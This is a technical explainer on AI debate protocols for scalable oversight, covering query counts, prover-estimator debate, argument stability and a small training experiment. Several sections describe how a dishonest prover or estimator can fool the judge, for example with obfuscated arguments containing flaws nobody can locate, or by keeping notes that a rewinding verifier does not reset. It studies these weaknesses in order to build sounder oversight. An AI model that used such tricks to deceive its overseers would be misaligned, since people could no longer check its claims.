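Checking the prover's report takes fewer answers when raters agree almost completely on a question. If the prover reports that everyone would say yes, a single no refutes it. When the true frequency of yes is lower than reported by 1/(12K), about 47K answers will include a no 98 percent of the time. For a chain of 100 certain judgements, where K is 100, this means 4,700 answers instead of 13 million. But the debate still doesn't save any answers on this chain, because asking every question takes only 100.

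### Looser tolerances

Practical polls are much less precise. The sample sizes below come from Hoeffding's inequality at 95 percent confidence, assuming that raters answer independently.

| Accuracy | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 184 |
| ±0.05 | 738 |
| ±0.01 | 18,444 |
| ±1/600 | 664,000 |

Many projects can run a poll accurate to ±0.1, but that is too coarse for the general theorem. If the tolerance is also 0.1, the opponent can rely on winning a dispute only when the stated probability is off by 0.2 or more. With K = 1, an undisputed error of almost 0.2 could raise the probability of a wrong yes from 1/3 to 0.53.

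The theorem has to cover computations that are right only two thirds of the time, though, and a more decisive computation can tolerate more error. Suppose the conclusion is the majority answer of 10,001 judgements, each with a yes frequency of 0.25, and a dishonest prover wants the majority to be yes. It can raise every stated probability to just under 0.45 without risking a dispute. The expected number of yes answers is then about 4,500, roughly ten standard deviations short of a majority. The prover's only realistic way to win is to make a much larger false report and get a lucky poll, which happens at most one time in 20. In this example, the debate needs only 184 answers from the judge instead of 10,001.

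It might be better to set the tolerance by simulating the actual plan than by using the formula for d. The tolerance could be about half of the largest shift in the frequencies that leaves the conclusion unchanged. Debaters who are good but imperfect forecasters would need some of that margin for their own errors.

The choice of tolerance matters for more than the verdict's accuracy. Holland and colleagues found in September 2026 that a verdict that is correct within the tolerance doesn't determine what else the debaters' reports convey.

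### The computer-checked version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on the constants in their paper. They also proved the theorem in Lean 4 with somewhat different constants, and advise anyone who is unsure to trust those. The code in Irving's announcement gives the order of play but no sample sizes, because it leaves the players' strategies open. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the repository has separate files for the protocol, the correctness theorems and the number of queries each player makes. A designer can get exact sample sizes from those files. Different constants would change the 20 million figure by a fixed factor, but it would still quadruple whenever K doubled.

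The computer check rules out gaps in the formal argument from assumptions to theorem, but it can't show that real raters meet those assumptions, for example that their answers are independent. Irving describes the theorem as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step", and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the main purpose of the exercise was to learn Lean.

The code can handle several oracles at once, but currently uses this only to count each player's queries separately. Irving expects future results to make more fundamental use of a second oracle, for machine heuristics that humans don't have access to.

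### When the prover writes the plan

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the version in which the prover writes and justifies the plan. The prover submits the plan and its justification before the first round. Together they are the witness, which in complexity theory means a proposed solution that someone else can check.

The right answer is now yes if the checking computation accepts some witness with probability above 2/3, and no if it accepts every witness with probability below 1/3. The theorem still holds, with the same probability bounds of 3/5 and 2/5 and the same resource bounds. If the claim is false, every witness has an acceptance probability below 1/3, so the earlier proof applies to whichever one a dishonest prover submits.

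The stated running times don't include the work of finding a good witness, because the theorem assumes the honest prover already has one. In practice, a lost debate can mean either that the claim is false or that the prover couldn't find a good witness.

The designer also has less control over K when a prover supplies a witness, because K has to hold for every plan and justification that the prover might submit, including ones written to be fragile, whereas with a fixed plan the designer only has to study how that plan responds to errors. The approach also requires that people could check the entire argument, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list computations with no human-checkable transcript of reasonable length as an open problem.

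### Cheaper protocols that assume fixed answers

Several papers from 2026 report query counts far below 20 million, but none of them allows the judge's answers to be random, so they don't solve the problem for this case.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how many bits the judging side has to read. One debater writes out the value of every gate (elementary logical operation) in a circuit that computes the answer, and the other points to a gate whose value is wrong. The verifier reads the address of that gate, its value and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the address takes 20 bits and the values take 3. The paper proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judging side needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length.

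Reading 23 bits is very different from judging a study, because a fixed rule determines whether a gate is correct. The paper also allows the debaters unlimited computing power. It lists the effect of human value judgements on the query count as an open problem, so the result gives no estimate of that count for a stochastic oracle.

The single-prover protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* do include an oracle that can represent human judgement, again with fixed answers. In the most efficient version for robust computations, the prover lists every question and answer in the computation, commits to the list with a cryptographic fingerprint so that it can't change the list later, and proves that the conclusion follows from it. The verifier then checks random entries with the oracle. If the conclusion is false and the computation is ε-robust, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. At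 ε = 0.1, 44 random checks find a wrong answer at least 99 percent of the time.

In general, Chen and colleagues' protocol needs on the order of 1/ε queries. If it has to withstand a prover with unlimited computing power, that number is multiplied by the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, one query is enough. That may suit a database, which can be converted into such a polynomial by a standard method, but it is a strong assumption about human judgement.

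*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar count, of order 1/ε up to logarithmic factors, without cryptography. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI system that acts as prover, asks it about one entry, restores the snapshot and asks about another. The prover can't adapt its answers to earlier questions, because it has no memory of them. This is much like questioning separate copies of a debater, and it fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

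Guan and colleagues also tested their protocol. The oracle was a classifier that identifies a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and the computations queried it between 256 and about 67 million times. Across this range, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. So few queries can give that much security only if each has about a 30 percent chance of exposing a false claim, which suggests that the test computations were extremely robust. The oracle also always gave the same answer to the same question, unlike a judge whose answers are random.

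| Protocol | Judge's answers | Main condition | Queries or bits read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, stochastic debate | Random | K-Lipschitz | Order K² (19.9 million at K = 1) |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, *Debate is efficient with your time* | Fixed | A known circuit | 23 bits for a million gates |
| Chen and colleagues, robust computation | Fixed | ε-robust | Order 1/ε (44 checks at ε = 0.1) |
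| Chen and colleagues, polynomial oracle | Fixed | Low-degree oracle | 1 |
| Guan and colleagues | Fixed | ε-robust | Order 1/ε (about 76 in their test) |

A designer could try to use one of the single-prover protocols with human raters by treating the majority answer to each question as the fixed answer, following Chen and colleagues' suggestion of majority votes for error-prone judges. Asking one rater per check wouldn't work, because a rater would contradict an honest list a quarter of the time on a question with a frequency of 0.75. But if every question has a frequency of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, the majority of 41 raters differs from the majority of the whole pool only about once in 3,600 polls. With 44 checks, the verifier would need about 1,800 answers and would wrongly reject an honest prover about 1 percent of the time.

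This is reasonable, and the method doesn't require an honest opponent. However, it verifies a different computation, one in which the majority decides every step and minority opinion has no effect on the conclusion. It is also unreliable on questions where raters are close to evenly split. An honest prover can't reliably predict which answer a poll of 41 will favour on such a question, so each such question in a check gives the verifier a nearly even chance of rejecting a correct result.

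## Running a debate in which one side gives probabilities

The protocol for random answers needs a prover that can work through every step of the plan, but an argument that people could check may be far too long for that. In recursive debate, as in the example of the primes below 1,000, nobody has to write out the whole argument, because the opponent keeps picking the part it disputes until the judge can settle what is left. But the opponent in that example could count the primes in each half, so it always knew where the error was.

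### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that the dishonest side in their experiments with human debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that fails a primality test but is too hard to factor. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the number has no factors, picks a number X, and offers two subclaims, that there is no factor below X and that there is none above X. At least one subclaim must be false. The opponent can honestly say only that there is an error somewhere, because if it could reliably identify a false subclaim, it could factor the number by repeating the question on smaller and smaller ranges. If only one subclaim is false at each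 split and the opponent guesses which, its chance of still following the error after 20 splits is about one in a million.

The prover can use the same reply against an honest argument. If the opponent proves that the primality test is reliable, the prover can say that some step of the proof must be wrong, though it doesn't know which. A judge who checks one step of the honest proof will find it correct, but the same is almost always true of the dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular example to cause trouble, because a judge might accept that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor.

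Their physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that is about 50 percent likely to be true otherwise. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that the subclaim supports the wrong answer, and repeats this one level down. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support a false conclusion.

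Honest arguments on these questions were long too. Two of them already had around 30 subclaims each with less than half of the argument tree drawn. At the ends of these arguments, the debaters' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100 percent and 96 percent, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of the judge.

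They had already found that win-or-lose verdicts reward exaggeration when debaters state probabilities. If the honest answer is 98 percent and a dishonest debater says 99.99 percent, the dishonest debater looks better 98 percent of the time. So they scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. The exaggerator then gains 0.02 in 98 percent of cases but loses 5.3 in the other 2 percent, and so scores lower on average. This removed the reason to exaggerate, but it didn't help anyone find a hidden flaw.

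### The protocol as a series of bets

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, the opponent states how likely the subclaims are to be true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong. The description below follows the July 2026 version, which corrects a mistake in an earlier version's definition of stability.

Take a number N that is the product of two secret primes, and a prover that claims N is prime. The debate has two rounds with ten subclaims each. (Two rounds would be too few for a number that is hard to factor, but they keep the arithmetic short.)

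1. The prover answers "prime". The estimator gives a probability that N is prime. It has run a primality test, so it says 0. A trusted random draw then comes out "prime" with that probability, and the prover earns a small opening payment if the draw matches its answer. Here it never does.
2. The prover claims that the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover splits its claim into ten subclaims. Each one states that N has no factor in a certain interval, and the ten intervals together cover the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N.
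4. The estimator gives a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 possible combinations of true and false. It knows that exactly one interval contains a factor, so it gives 1/10 to each of the ten combinations with a single false subclaim.
5. A second random draw picks one of these combinations. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand turns it into an answer to the main claim, which in this case is true only if all ten subclaims are true. The prover's bet from step 2 settles on this answer.
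6. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round. The estimator's distribution gives it a probability of 0.9, and the prover now has to claim that 0.9 is too low, too high or about right.

After the second round, the judge decides whether the last remaining interval contains a factor, and that answer settles the final bet. It is the only answer the debate needs from a human. If the judge needs evidence, a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies it, so the prover can't tailor the evidence to how the debate went.

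The prover's payment in round k is

r^k · a · (z − p)

where p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and z is 1 if the bet settles on "true" and 0 if it settles on "false". The number a is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

This amounts to trading a ticket that pays 1 if the claim turns out to be true. The estimator sets the price p and must accept any trade. A prover buys a ticket if it says the price is too low and sells one if it says the price is too high.

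The stakes grow because k counts down to 0 and r is 1/ρ, where ρ measures how much the argument amplifies errors. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, the stakes are as follows.

| Stage | What settles it | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Opening payment | A draw from the estimator's first probability | 1/64 |
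| First bet | A draw from its distribution over the first ten subclaims | 1/16 |
| Second bet | A draw from its distribution over the next ten | 1/4 |
| Final bet | The judge's answer | 1 |

In the first two bets, the estimator sets both the price and the odds on which the bet settles, so it loses nothing on average as long as the two agree. They agree in the example because every combination the estimator might draw contains a false subclaim, so the main claim always comes out false, as the price of 0 implied.

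The estimator needs to give a joint distribution over the subclaims. If it could only give each one a separate probability of 0.9, and the draws were independent, all ten would be true with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A prover that had bought at 0 would then win 0.35 on average before the stake, even though the estimator was right that N isn't prime.

### What an honest prover can count on

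Suppose the main claim is true, the prover is honest, and the estimator falsely gives the claim a probability of 0.2. This lowers the estimator's opening payment by 0.8 × 1/64, or 0.0125. The prover says the price is too low and buys.

If the estimator then gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, they imply that the main claim is true, and the prover wins 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05. To avoid that loss, the estimator must keep the main claim's probability at 0.2. In a 4-stable argument, this requires an error of at least 0.2 on some subclaim, which the prover picks. If the estimator is honest in the next round, the prover wins 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05. If the estimator keeps lying, some subclaim is still off by at least 0.05 when the judge settles the last bet, which has a stake of 1.

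Spreading a lie over many subclaims doesn't help the estimator, because each round lets it shrink the error by a factor of 4 at most but also multiplies the stake by 4. Starting honestly and lying later doesn't help either, because the prover wins back at least as much as it loses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the general result as Theorem 6.1. Let L(x) be the right answer to question x, A(x) the prover's answer, V(x) the prover's total payoff including the opening payment, and d the number of rounds.

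**Completeness.** Suppose that, for at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions, some available prover strategy can split the claim and correctly answer every subclaim that comes up, and that its splits are ρ-stable for at least a fraction 1 − γ. Then there is a prover strategy for which, against any estimator and on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions,

E[V(x)] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1).

**Soundness.** For every available prover strategy, there is an estimator for which

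E[V(x)] ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η

where the average is over questions as well as random draws, and η is a margin that the designer chooses. The estimator is a circuit whose size is of order q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per round and n the length of the question. Each of its gates may run the prover's own strategy.

In the example, an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/64 per debate. A prover that gives the wrong answer half the time earns at most 1/128 + η on average, and one that is always wrong earns at most η. The soundness result holds even if the argument is unstable and no one can answer the subclaims. In a corollary about training, η is ε/ρ^(d+1) for some small ε. If the conditions for completeness hold on nearly all questions, a prover at equilibrium answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrong.

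### As accurate as the prover can detect

For soundness, the estimator's probabilities need only be close enough to the truth that the prover can't find a profitable bet. The estimator can meet this requirement even on subclaims that it can't solve, because the prover can't solve them either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalise this as indistinguishability. A test f is any calculation within the prover's means that looks at a question x, a set of answers to the subclaims and the estimator's distribution h(x), and returns a score between −1 and 1. The estimator is indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if for every such test

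| E[f(x, true answers, h(x))] − E[f(x, answers drawn from h(x), h(x))] | < δ.

Every bet the prover could place corresponds to a test of this kind. If the estimator's probabilities were exactly right, the prover would earn nothing from any bet. So if no test can distinguish the true answers from simulated ones, the prover can't earn much from any bet settled by the true answers.

This resembles calibration, which requires that about 90 percent of the claims a forecaster puts at 0.9 are true. The test for calibration uses only the stated probability, but the prover's tests can also use the content of a claim. If half of all subclaims are true, an estimator that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. But if the prover can identify a kind of subclaim that is true more often, it can buy tickets on those at 0.5 and profit. The estimator loses nothing from patterns that the prover can't compute.

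The proof constructs the estimator by repeated correction, starting with equal probabilities for all 2^q combinations of answers. Whenever one of the prover's tests can tell the estimator's answers from the true ones, the proof shifts the probabilities in the direction that the test indicates. After on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections, no test can tell the two apart.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would still have to find it.

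In the prime example, the estimator's ignorance does little harm. If the prover picks one of the ten subclaims at random, it will most likely pick a true one, for which 0.9 is off by 1/10. In the next round, the estimator gives probability 0.9 to all ten new subclaims being true and 0.01 to each combination with a single false one. Each subclaim then has probability 0.99, so the error on a true one is 1/100. If the prover buys at 0.99, it wins 0.01 in 99 percent of debates and loses 0.99 in the rest, for an average gain of 0.

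A prover that knew where the factor was could follow it down through both rounds, bet against its own last subclaim at 0.99 and win 0.99, about 63 times what an honest prover can count on. In the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving says the protocol therefore needs both debaters to have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If the prover is a stronger model or a very different one, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

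The protocol also hurts some honest provers. Suppose N is prime and an honest prover uses the same intervals. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities as before (0, then 0.9, then 0.99). The prover then earns nothing on average until the judge confirms the last subclaim, which earns the prover 0.01. That is less than the 1/64 it would get from an honest estimator, so the estimator gains by lying. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true isn't 4-stable. With ρ = 10 the guarantee would hold, but it would be only 1/1,000.

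Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that their result doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes replied that she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. In her view, the problem had always been to distinguish honest arguments of this shape from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can easily be sound if it rejects both. Her objection seems right for long chains of reasoning. How much it matters depends on how often an honest prover can instead find an argument with several independent lines of evidence.

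### What the estimator costs

The estimator's circuit grows very quickly with the number of subclaims, because it must output a probability for every combination of answers.

| Subclaims per round (q) | Combinations (2^q) | 2^(3q) | q · 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 512 | 1,536 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 10.7 billion |

The theorem multiplies the last column by n · d²/η² and an unspecified constant. Going from three subclaims to ten makes the bound about 7 million times larger, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. A designer would do better with many narrow rounds than with a few wide ones. Reaching a million end points takes 13 rounds of three subclaims or six rounds of ten. However, each extra round divides the honest prover's guaranteed payment by ρ, and η must shrink with it.

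A trained language model might produce good probabilities with far less work than the bound allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest reading them from the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, or estimating them by sampling the model several times.

Li and colleagues also object that the theorem's soundness guarantee holds only on average over questions, and that the right estimator depends on the prover's strategy, so the estimator has to keep adapting during training. Their protocol covers the same class of problems without an estimator. The opponent first checks that the argument isn't too sensitive to errors, then draws one subclaim at random, with weights that depend on the structure of the argument. It catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d on every question, whatever the prover does. With ρ = 4 and two rounds this is 1/16, so 72 repetitions catch a false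 claim 99 percent of the time. An honest prover with a stable argument never loses. In theory, then, a designer whose judge gives fixed answers no longer needs one side to give probabilities for these problems.

### If the judge's answers are random

Theorem 6.1 also assumes a deterministic oracle, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't extend it to a stochastic one. What follows is an inference from the payment rule and the proof, not a published result.

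The final payment, a · (z − p), is linear in the judge's answer z. If raters say yes with frequency π, the payment averages a · (π − p), the same as if the bet settled on π. Suppose π is 0.75 and the estimator's price is 0.7. A prover that buys gains 0.3 three times in four and loses 0.7 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.05. So the final payment works on average with a random judge, and a single rater per debate is enough.

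The randomness makes training noisy. The standard deviation of this payment is about 0.43, so it would take about 300 debates for an average gain of 0.05 to be two standard errors above zero. Taking a majority vote would reduce the noise but change what the estimator has to predict, because if each of three raters says yes with probability 0.75, the majority says yes with probability 0.84.

Soundness probably holds too. The proof's main lemma allows the true answers to be random, so the raters' frequencies can be the target for an estimator. The opening payment would then depend on how likely the full computation is to give the prover's answer.

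But the guarantee for honest provers fails in general. Suppose a conclusion needs ten yes answers, and raters say yes to each question independently with probability 0.9, so the conclusion should have a probability of about 0.35. A dishonest estimator can reuse the distribution from the prime example, in which exactly one subclaim is always false, and give the conclusion a probability of 0. Its probability of 0.9 for each subclaim is still correct, so the prover has no error to pick out in the next round. This couldn't happen with fixed answers, because the correct probabilities for the subclaims would all be 0 or 1, and only one joint distribution would fit them.

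A designer could block this by making the estimator treat subclaims as independent. But then an honest estimator couldn't express that one of the ten is false and nobody knows which, and the obfuscated argument would work again.

### A first experiment with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate, in what they describe as the first end-to-end experiment of this kind. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator assigned each one a probability, and the prover chose which one to pursue.

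Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model with about a billion parameters. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge, checking the last subclaim several times and deciding by majority vote. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. It updated the estimator after every iteration and the prover after every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to a nearly fixed prover, as recommended on theoretical grounds.

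The rewards differed from the protocol's bets. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the correct answer (1 or 0). They rewarded the prover for exposing subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for splits that led to correct final answers. They trained the prover with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and penalised it for diverging too far from the original model.

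Neither debater learned much. The estimator's Brier score avoided some of the worst peaks that the researchers saw with untrained models on 300 held-out questions, but it kept fluctuating without steadily improving. A few of the untrained models' Brier scores were perfect, but these came from debates in which the estimator failed to give a valid probability. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its outputs changed little from those of the original model.

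Larger models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, didn't help. The Brier score still fluctuated, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations and used 200 GB of GPU memory. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probability was near 0.5 at every level.

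Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't automatically become learnable through gradient-based training. They call the failure structural rather than merely a matter of scale, but they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among its likely causes. Their abstract mentions strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

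The experiment provides little evidence about whether Theorem 6.1 describes what well-trained debaters would do. Completeness assumes a prover that can answer all its own subclaims and split claims in a stable way, but these provers couldn't produce a coherent split. Soundness assumes an estimator that has adapted well to the prover, but this estimator's probabilities never steadily improved. The judge's verdict on the last subclaim also provided labels for the subclaims above it, so an incoherent split would have made those labels unreliable. Guan and Hou also tested the 2025 version of the protocol, on questions without deliberately hidden flaws.

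The proof leaves open whether training will find a good estimator, even if one exists, and the results bear more directly on this gap. Guan and Hou recommend closing it in stages. They would first use subclaims that a program can check, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities for new subclaims improve, and only then let the prover learn. Deep debates with hidden flaws would come last.

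## Checking that a conclusion survives small shifts in its subclaims

Some true claims would go unrewarded even if the debaters were perfectly trained. An honest prover's guaranteed reward depends on the stability of its argument, and some correct arguments are stable only for very large values of ρ. A designer needs a way to calculate ρ for a given argument and to know what happens when ρ is large.

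### What the condition requires

The condition, Definition 5.3 in the July 2026 version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper, concerns a single split of a claim into q subclaims. Let z* be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and let M be the agreed rule that turns a list of answers into an answer to the main claim. M is ρ-stable at z* if the following holds for every ε and every joint distribution of answers z:

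if P[z_i ≠ z*_i] ≤ ε for every i, then P[M(z) ≠ M(z*)] ≤ ρε.

Here ε limits each subclaim's marginal probability of being wrong, which is its overall chance of being wrong without conditioning on the other subclaims. It doesn't limit how the errors are correlated, so they can be independent, all occur together, or occur only one at a time.

Completeness needs this condition because a dishonest estimator can otherwise spread one large lie over many subclaims, as it could with the ten intervals. In a correct proof with 1,000 necessary steps, it can make exactly one randomly chosen step false in each draw. The proof then fails in every draw, but a bet on any one step wins only 0.001 of the stake.

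Soundness doesn't need the condition, because the estimator defends itself by giving probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, and this works however fragile the prover's argument is. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a pull request (a proposed change to a program) that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably contains many bugs, but neither the programmer nor the reviewer can say where. The estimator can give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and the prover can't reliably pick one that is too low.

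If an argument is less stable than the designer assumed, a prover may earn too little reward for defending a true claim, but it doesn't earn more for defending a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness rather than safety. When an argument lacks stability, training gives the prover no reliable incentive to prefer the true answer. According to the 2025 preprint of their paper, the designer can at least detect when the conditions for completeness fail, because the prover's average reward drops below a known threshold.

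### Calculating ρ

The smallest ρ for which a rule is stable equals its fractional block sensitivity, a measure that computer scientists already use for rules with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. To calculate it, start from the correct answers and look for overturning groups. A set of subclaims B is an overturning group if reversing exactly the answers in B changes the conclusion. Give each overturning group a weight w_B of at least zero, and then

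maximise Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

The constraint means that the weights of all the groups containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1.

These weights are rescaled error probabilities. Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and let p_B be the probability that the wrong answers are exactly those in B. For any subclaim, the p_B of the groups containing it add up to at most ε. Dividing every p_B by ε therefore gives a permitted set of weights, so the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ε times the largest possible total weight. Conversely, multiplying the weights with the largest total by a small enough ε gives a distribution of errors that reaches this bound, so the bound would fail for any smaller ρ.

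When a conclusion is decided by the majority of three subclaims and all three are true, any two subclaims form an overturning group. Each subclaim belongs to two of the three pairs, so each pair can have a weight of 1/2, for a total of 1.5. If each pair fails together 5 percent of the time, each subclaim is wrong 10 percent of the time and the conclusion is wrong 15 percent of the time. The measure is "fractional" because it allows weights such as 1/2. With whole weights, only one pair could be counted, and the total would be 1.

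If the conclusion needs all q subclaims, each one is an overturning group by itself and can have a weight of 1, so ρ is q.

For a majority vote over many subclaims, let s be the share that are true. To overturn the vote, errors have to reverse at least (s − 1/2)q of the sq true subclaims. Each true subclaim can contribute at most 1 to the groups that contain it, so the total weight is at most

sq / ((s − 1/2)q) = s / (s − 1/2),

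and spreading the weight evenly over all groups of the smallest size reaches this limit.

| Rule for the conclusion | Correct answers | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 10 is enough | At least one true | 1 |
| Majority of 3 | All true | 1.5 |
| Majority of many | All true | 2 |
| Majority of many | 90% true | 2.25 |
| Majority of many | Two thirds true | 4 |
| Majority of many | 51% true | 51 |
| All of 10 must be true | All true | 10 |
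| All of 10 must be true | At least one false | 1 |

ρ is also 4 in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example about studies of a drug. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding near-ties. Going from 51 percent to two thirds cuts ρ from 51 to 4, while going from 90 percent to unanimity hardly changes it. The last two rows show that ρ depends on the correct answers as well as on the rule. Small shifts in the subclaims can easily upset a proof that ten things all hold, but an honest prover's argument that they don't all hold is very stable.

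This dependence is awkward for a designer, who doesn't know the correct answers in advance and has to calculate ρ for the answers the prover claims, or for the worst plausible ones. The calculation is easy when q is small. With ten subclaims, there are at most 1,023 groups and ten constraints, which an ordinary computer can handle almost instantly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn and see whether the conclusion changes. That check is much weaker than stability. If 52 of 99 studies favour a drug, reversing any single study leaves the majority in place, but reversing three overturns it. In this example, ρ is 52/3, or about 17.

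### What many rounds cost

An error can grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so the number of debates needed for a training signal grows roughly like ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with q^d, the number of end points in the argument. Finding a single hidden flaw by following subclaims at random would take about q^d debates.

In a ten-level tree where every claim is the majority of three subclaims, all of them true, ρ is 1.5, so about 58 debates (1.5^10) would give a training signal. A random search for one particular end point would take about 59,000 tries, because the tree has 3^10 = 59,049 end points.

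That comparison overstates the protocol's advantage, though, because a single false end point can't make the top claim in this tree false. For the top claim to be false, at least two of its three subclaims must be false, then at least two of the three below each of those, and so on down to at least 1,024 false end points. A random search would therefore hit one about once in 58 debates too. The advantage comes from the shape of the argument rather than from the estimator's probabilities. This fits the result of Li and colleagues, whose protocol uses no estimator and draws subclaims at random once the opponent has checked that the argument is stable.

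If each claim needs all three of its subclaims, ρ is 3 and ρ^d is 59,049, so nothing is saved. Splitting such an argument differently does not help either. A proof with 1,024 necessary steps gives 2^10 = 1,024 if the prover halves it ten times, and 32^2 = 1,024 if the prover cuts it into 32 parts and then cuts each part into 32.

### The mistake in the 2025 definition

The preprint used conditional probabilities. The estimator went through the subclaims in order and gave each one a probability that could depend on the answers already drawn. Let p_i(z_{<i}) be the correct probability for subclaim i after the earlier answers z_{<i}, which is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The rule M was (ε, ρ)-stable if, for every other set of probabilities q_i with

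|p_i(z_{<i}) − q_i(z_{<i})| < ε for every i and every z,

the probability that M outputs yes changed by less than ρε. The value of ρ had to be below 1, and the main theorem used 1/2, so errors had to shrink on their way up to the conclusion.

This resembles the new definition but allows far fewer kinds of error. Each answer has to be nearly certain to be right even after earlier answers have been wrong, which excludes subclaims that fail together. For a majority of three true subclaims with an ε of 0.1, the conclusion can be wrong at most 2.8 percent of the time, which is below the 5 percent that a ρ of 1/2 allows. Under the new definition, it can be wrong 15 percent of the time. The new definition also prevents ρ from being below 1 for any conclusion that depends on its subclaims, because a whole overturning group can fail at once with probability ε.

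Three co-authors who joined for the revision found an error in the preprint's main theorem, and the July 2026 version repairs it by using marginal probabilities instead. The preprint's rules are enough to show how conditional probabilities cause trouble. Return to the number with two secret prime factors and the ten intervals, exactly one of which contains a factor. An honest estimator makes each interval equally likely to be the bad one. Suppose the random draw makes the third subclaim false. The conditional probabilities along the way are then:

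| Subclaim | Probability given the earlier draws | What anyone can really know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 8/9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 0.9 |
| 4 to 10 | 1 | 0.9 |

Once the third subclaim is drawn as false, the estimator must give the others probability 1, since only one can be false. But the draw is simulated, so it gives no information about where the factor really is. The preprint's protocol used this conditional probability to set the terms of the next round's bet. So the prover could choose subclaim 10, say that a probability of 1 was too high, and gain 0.1 of the next stake on average. It could do this in nine draws out of ten without knowing anything about the factor.

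The estimator can't avoid this by choosing other odds. If every draw has to contain a false subclaim, then whenever the earlier subclaims are all true, the estimator must eventually give one a probability of 0, and the prover can bet on it. If some draws contain no false subclaim, the prover can win its bet on the main claim instead. Either way, a prover with a false claim profits from a flaw nobody can find, which soundness is supposed to prevent.

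With marginal probabilities, subclaim 10 gets probability 0.9 whatever the draw, so the trick no longer works. But completeness becomes harder to satisfy, because the prover can now rely only on every marginal probability being nearly right. The argument therefore has to hold under every joint distribution with those marginals.

### When errors come together

The K-Lipschitz condition, the measure for debates with random answers, covers a whole computation and assumes independent draws. Stability covers only one split and takes the correct answers as fixed, but it allows any dependence between errors. For a fixed list of questions with fixed correct answers, K can't exceed ρ, because ρ has to cover independent errors as well as dependent ones.

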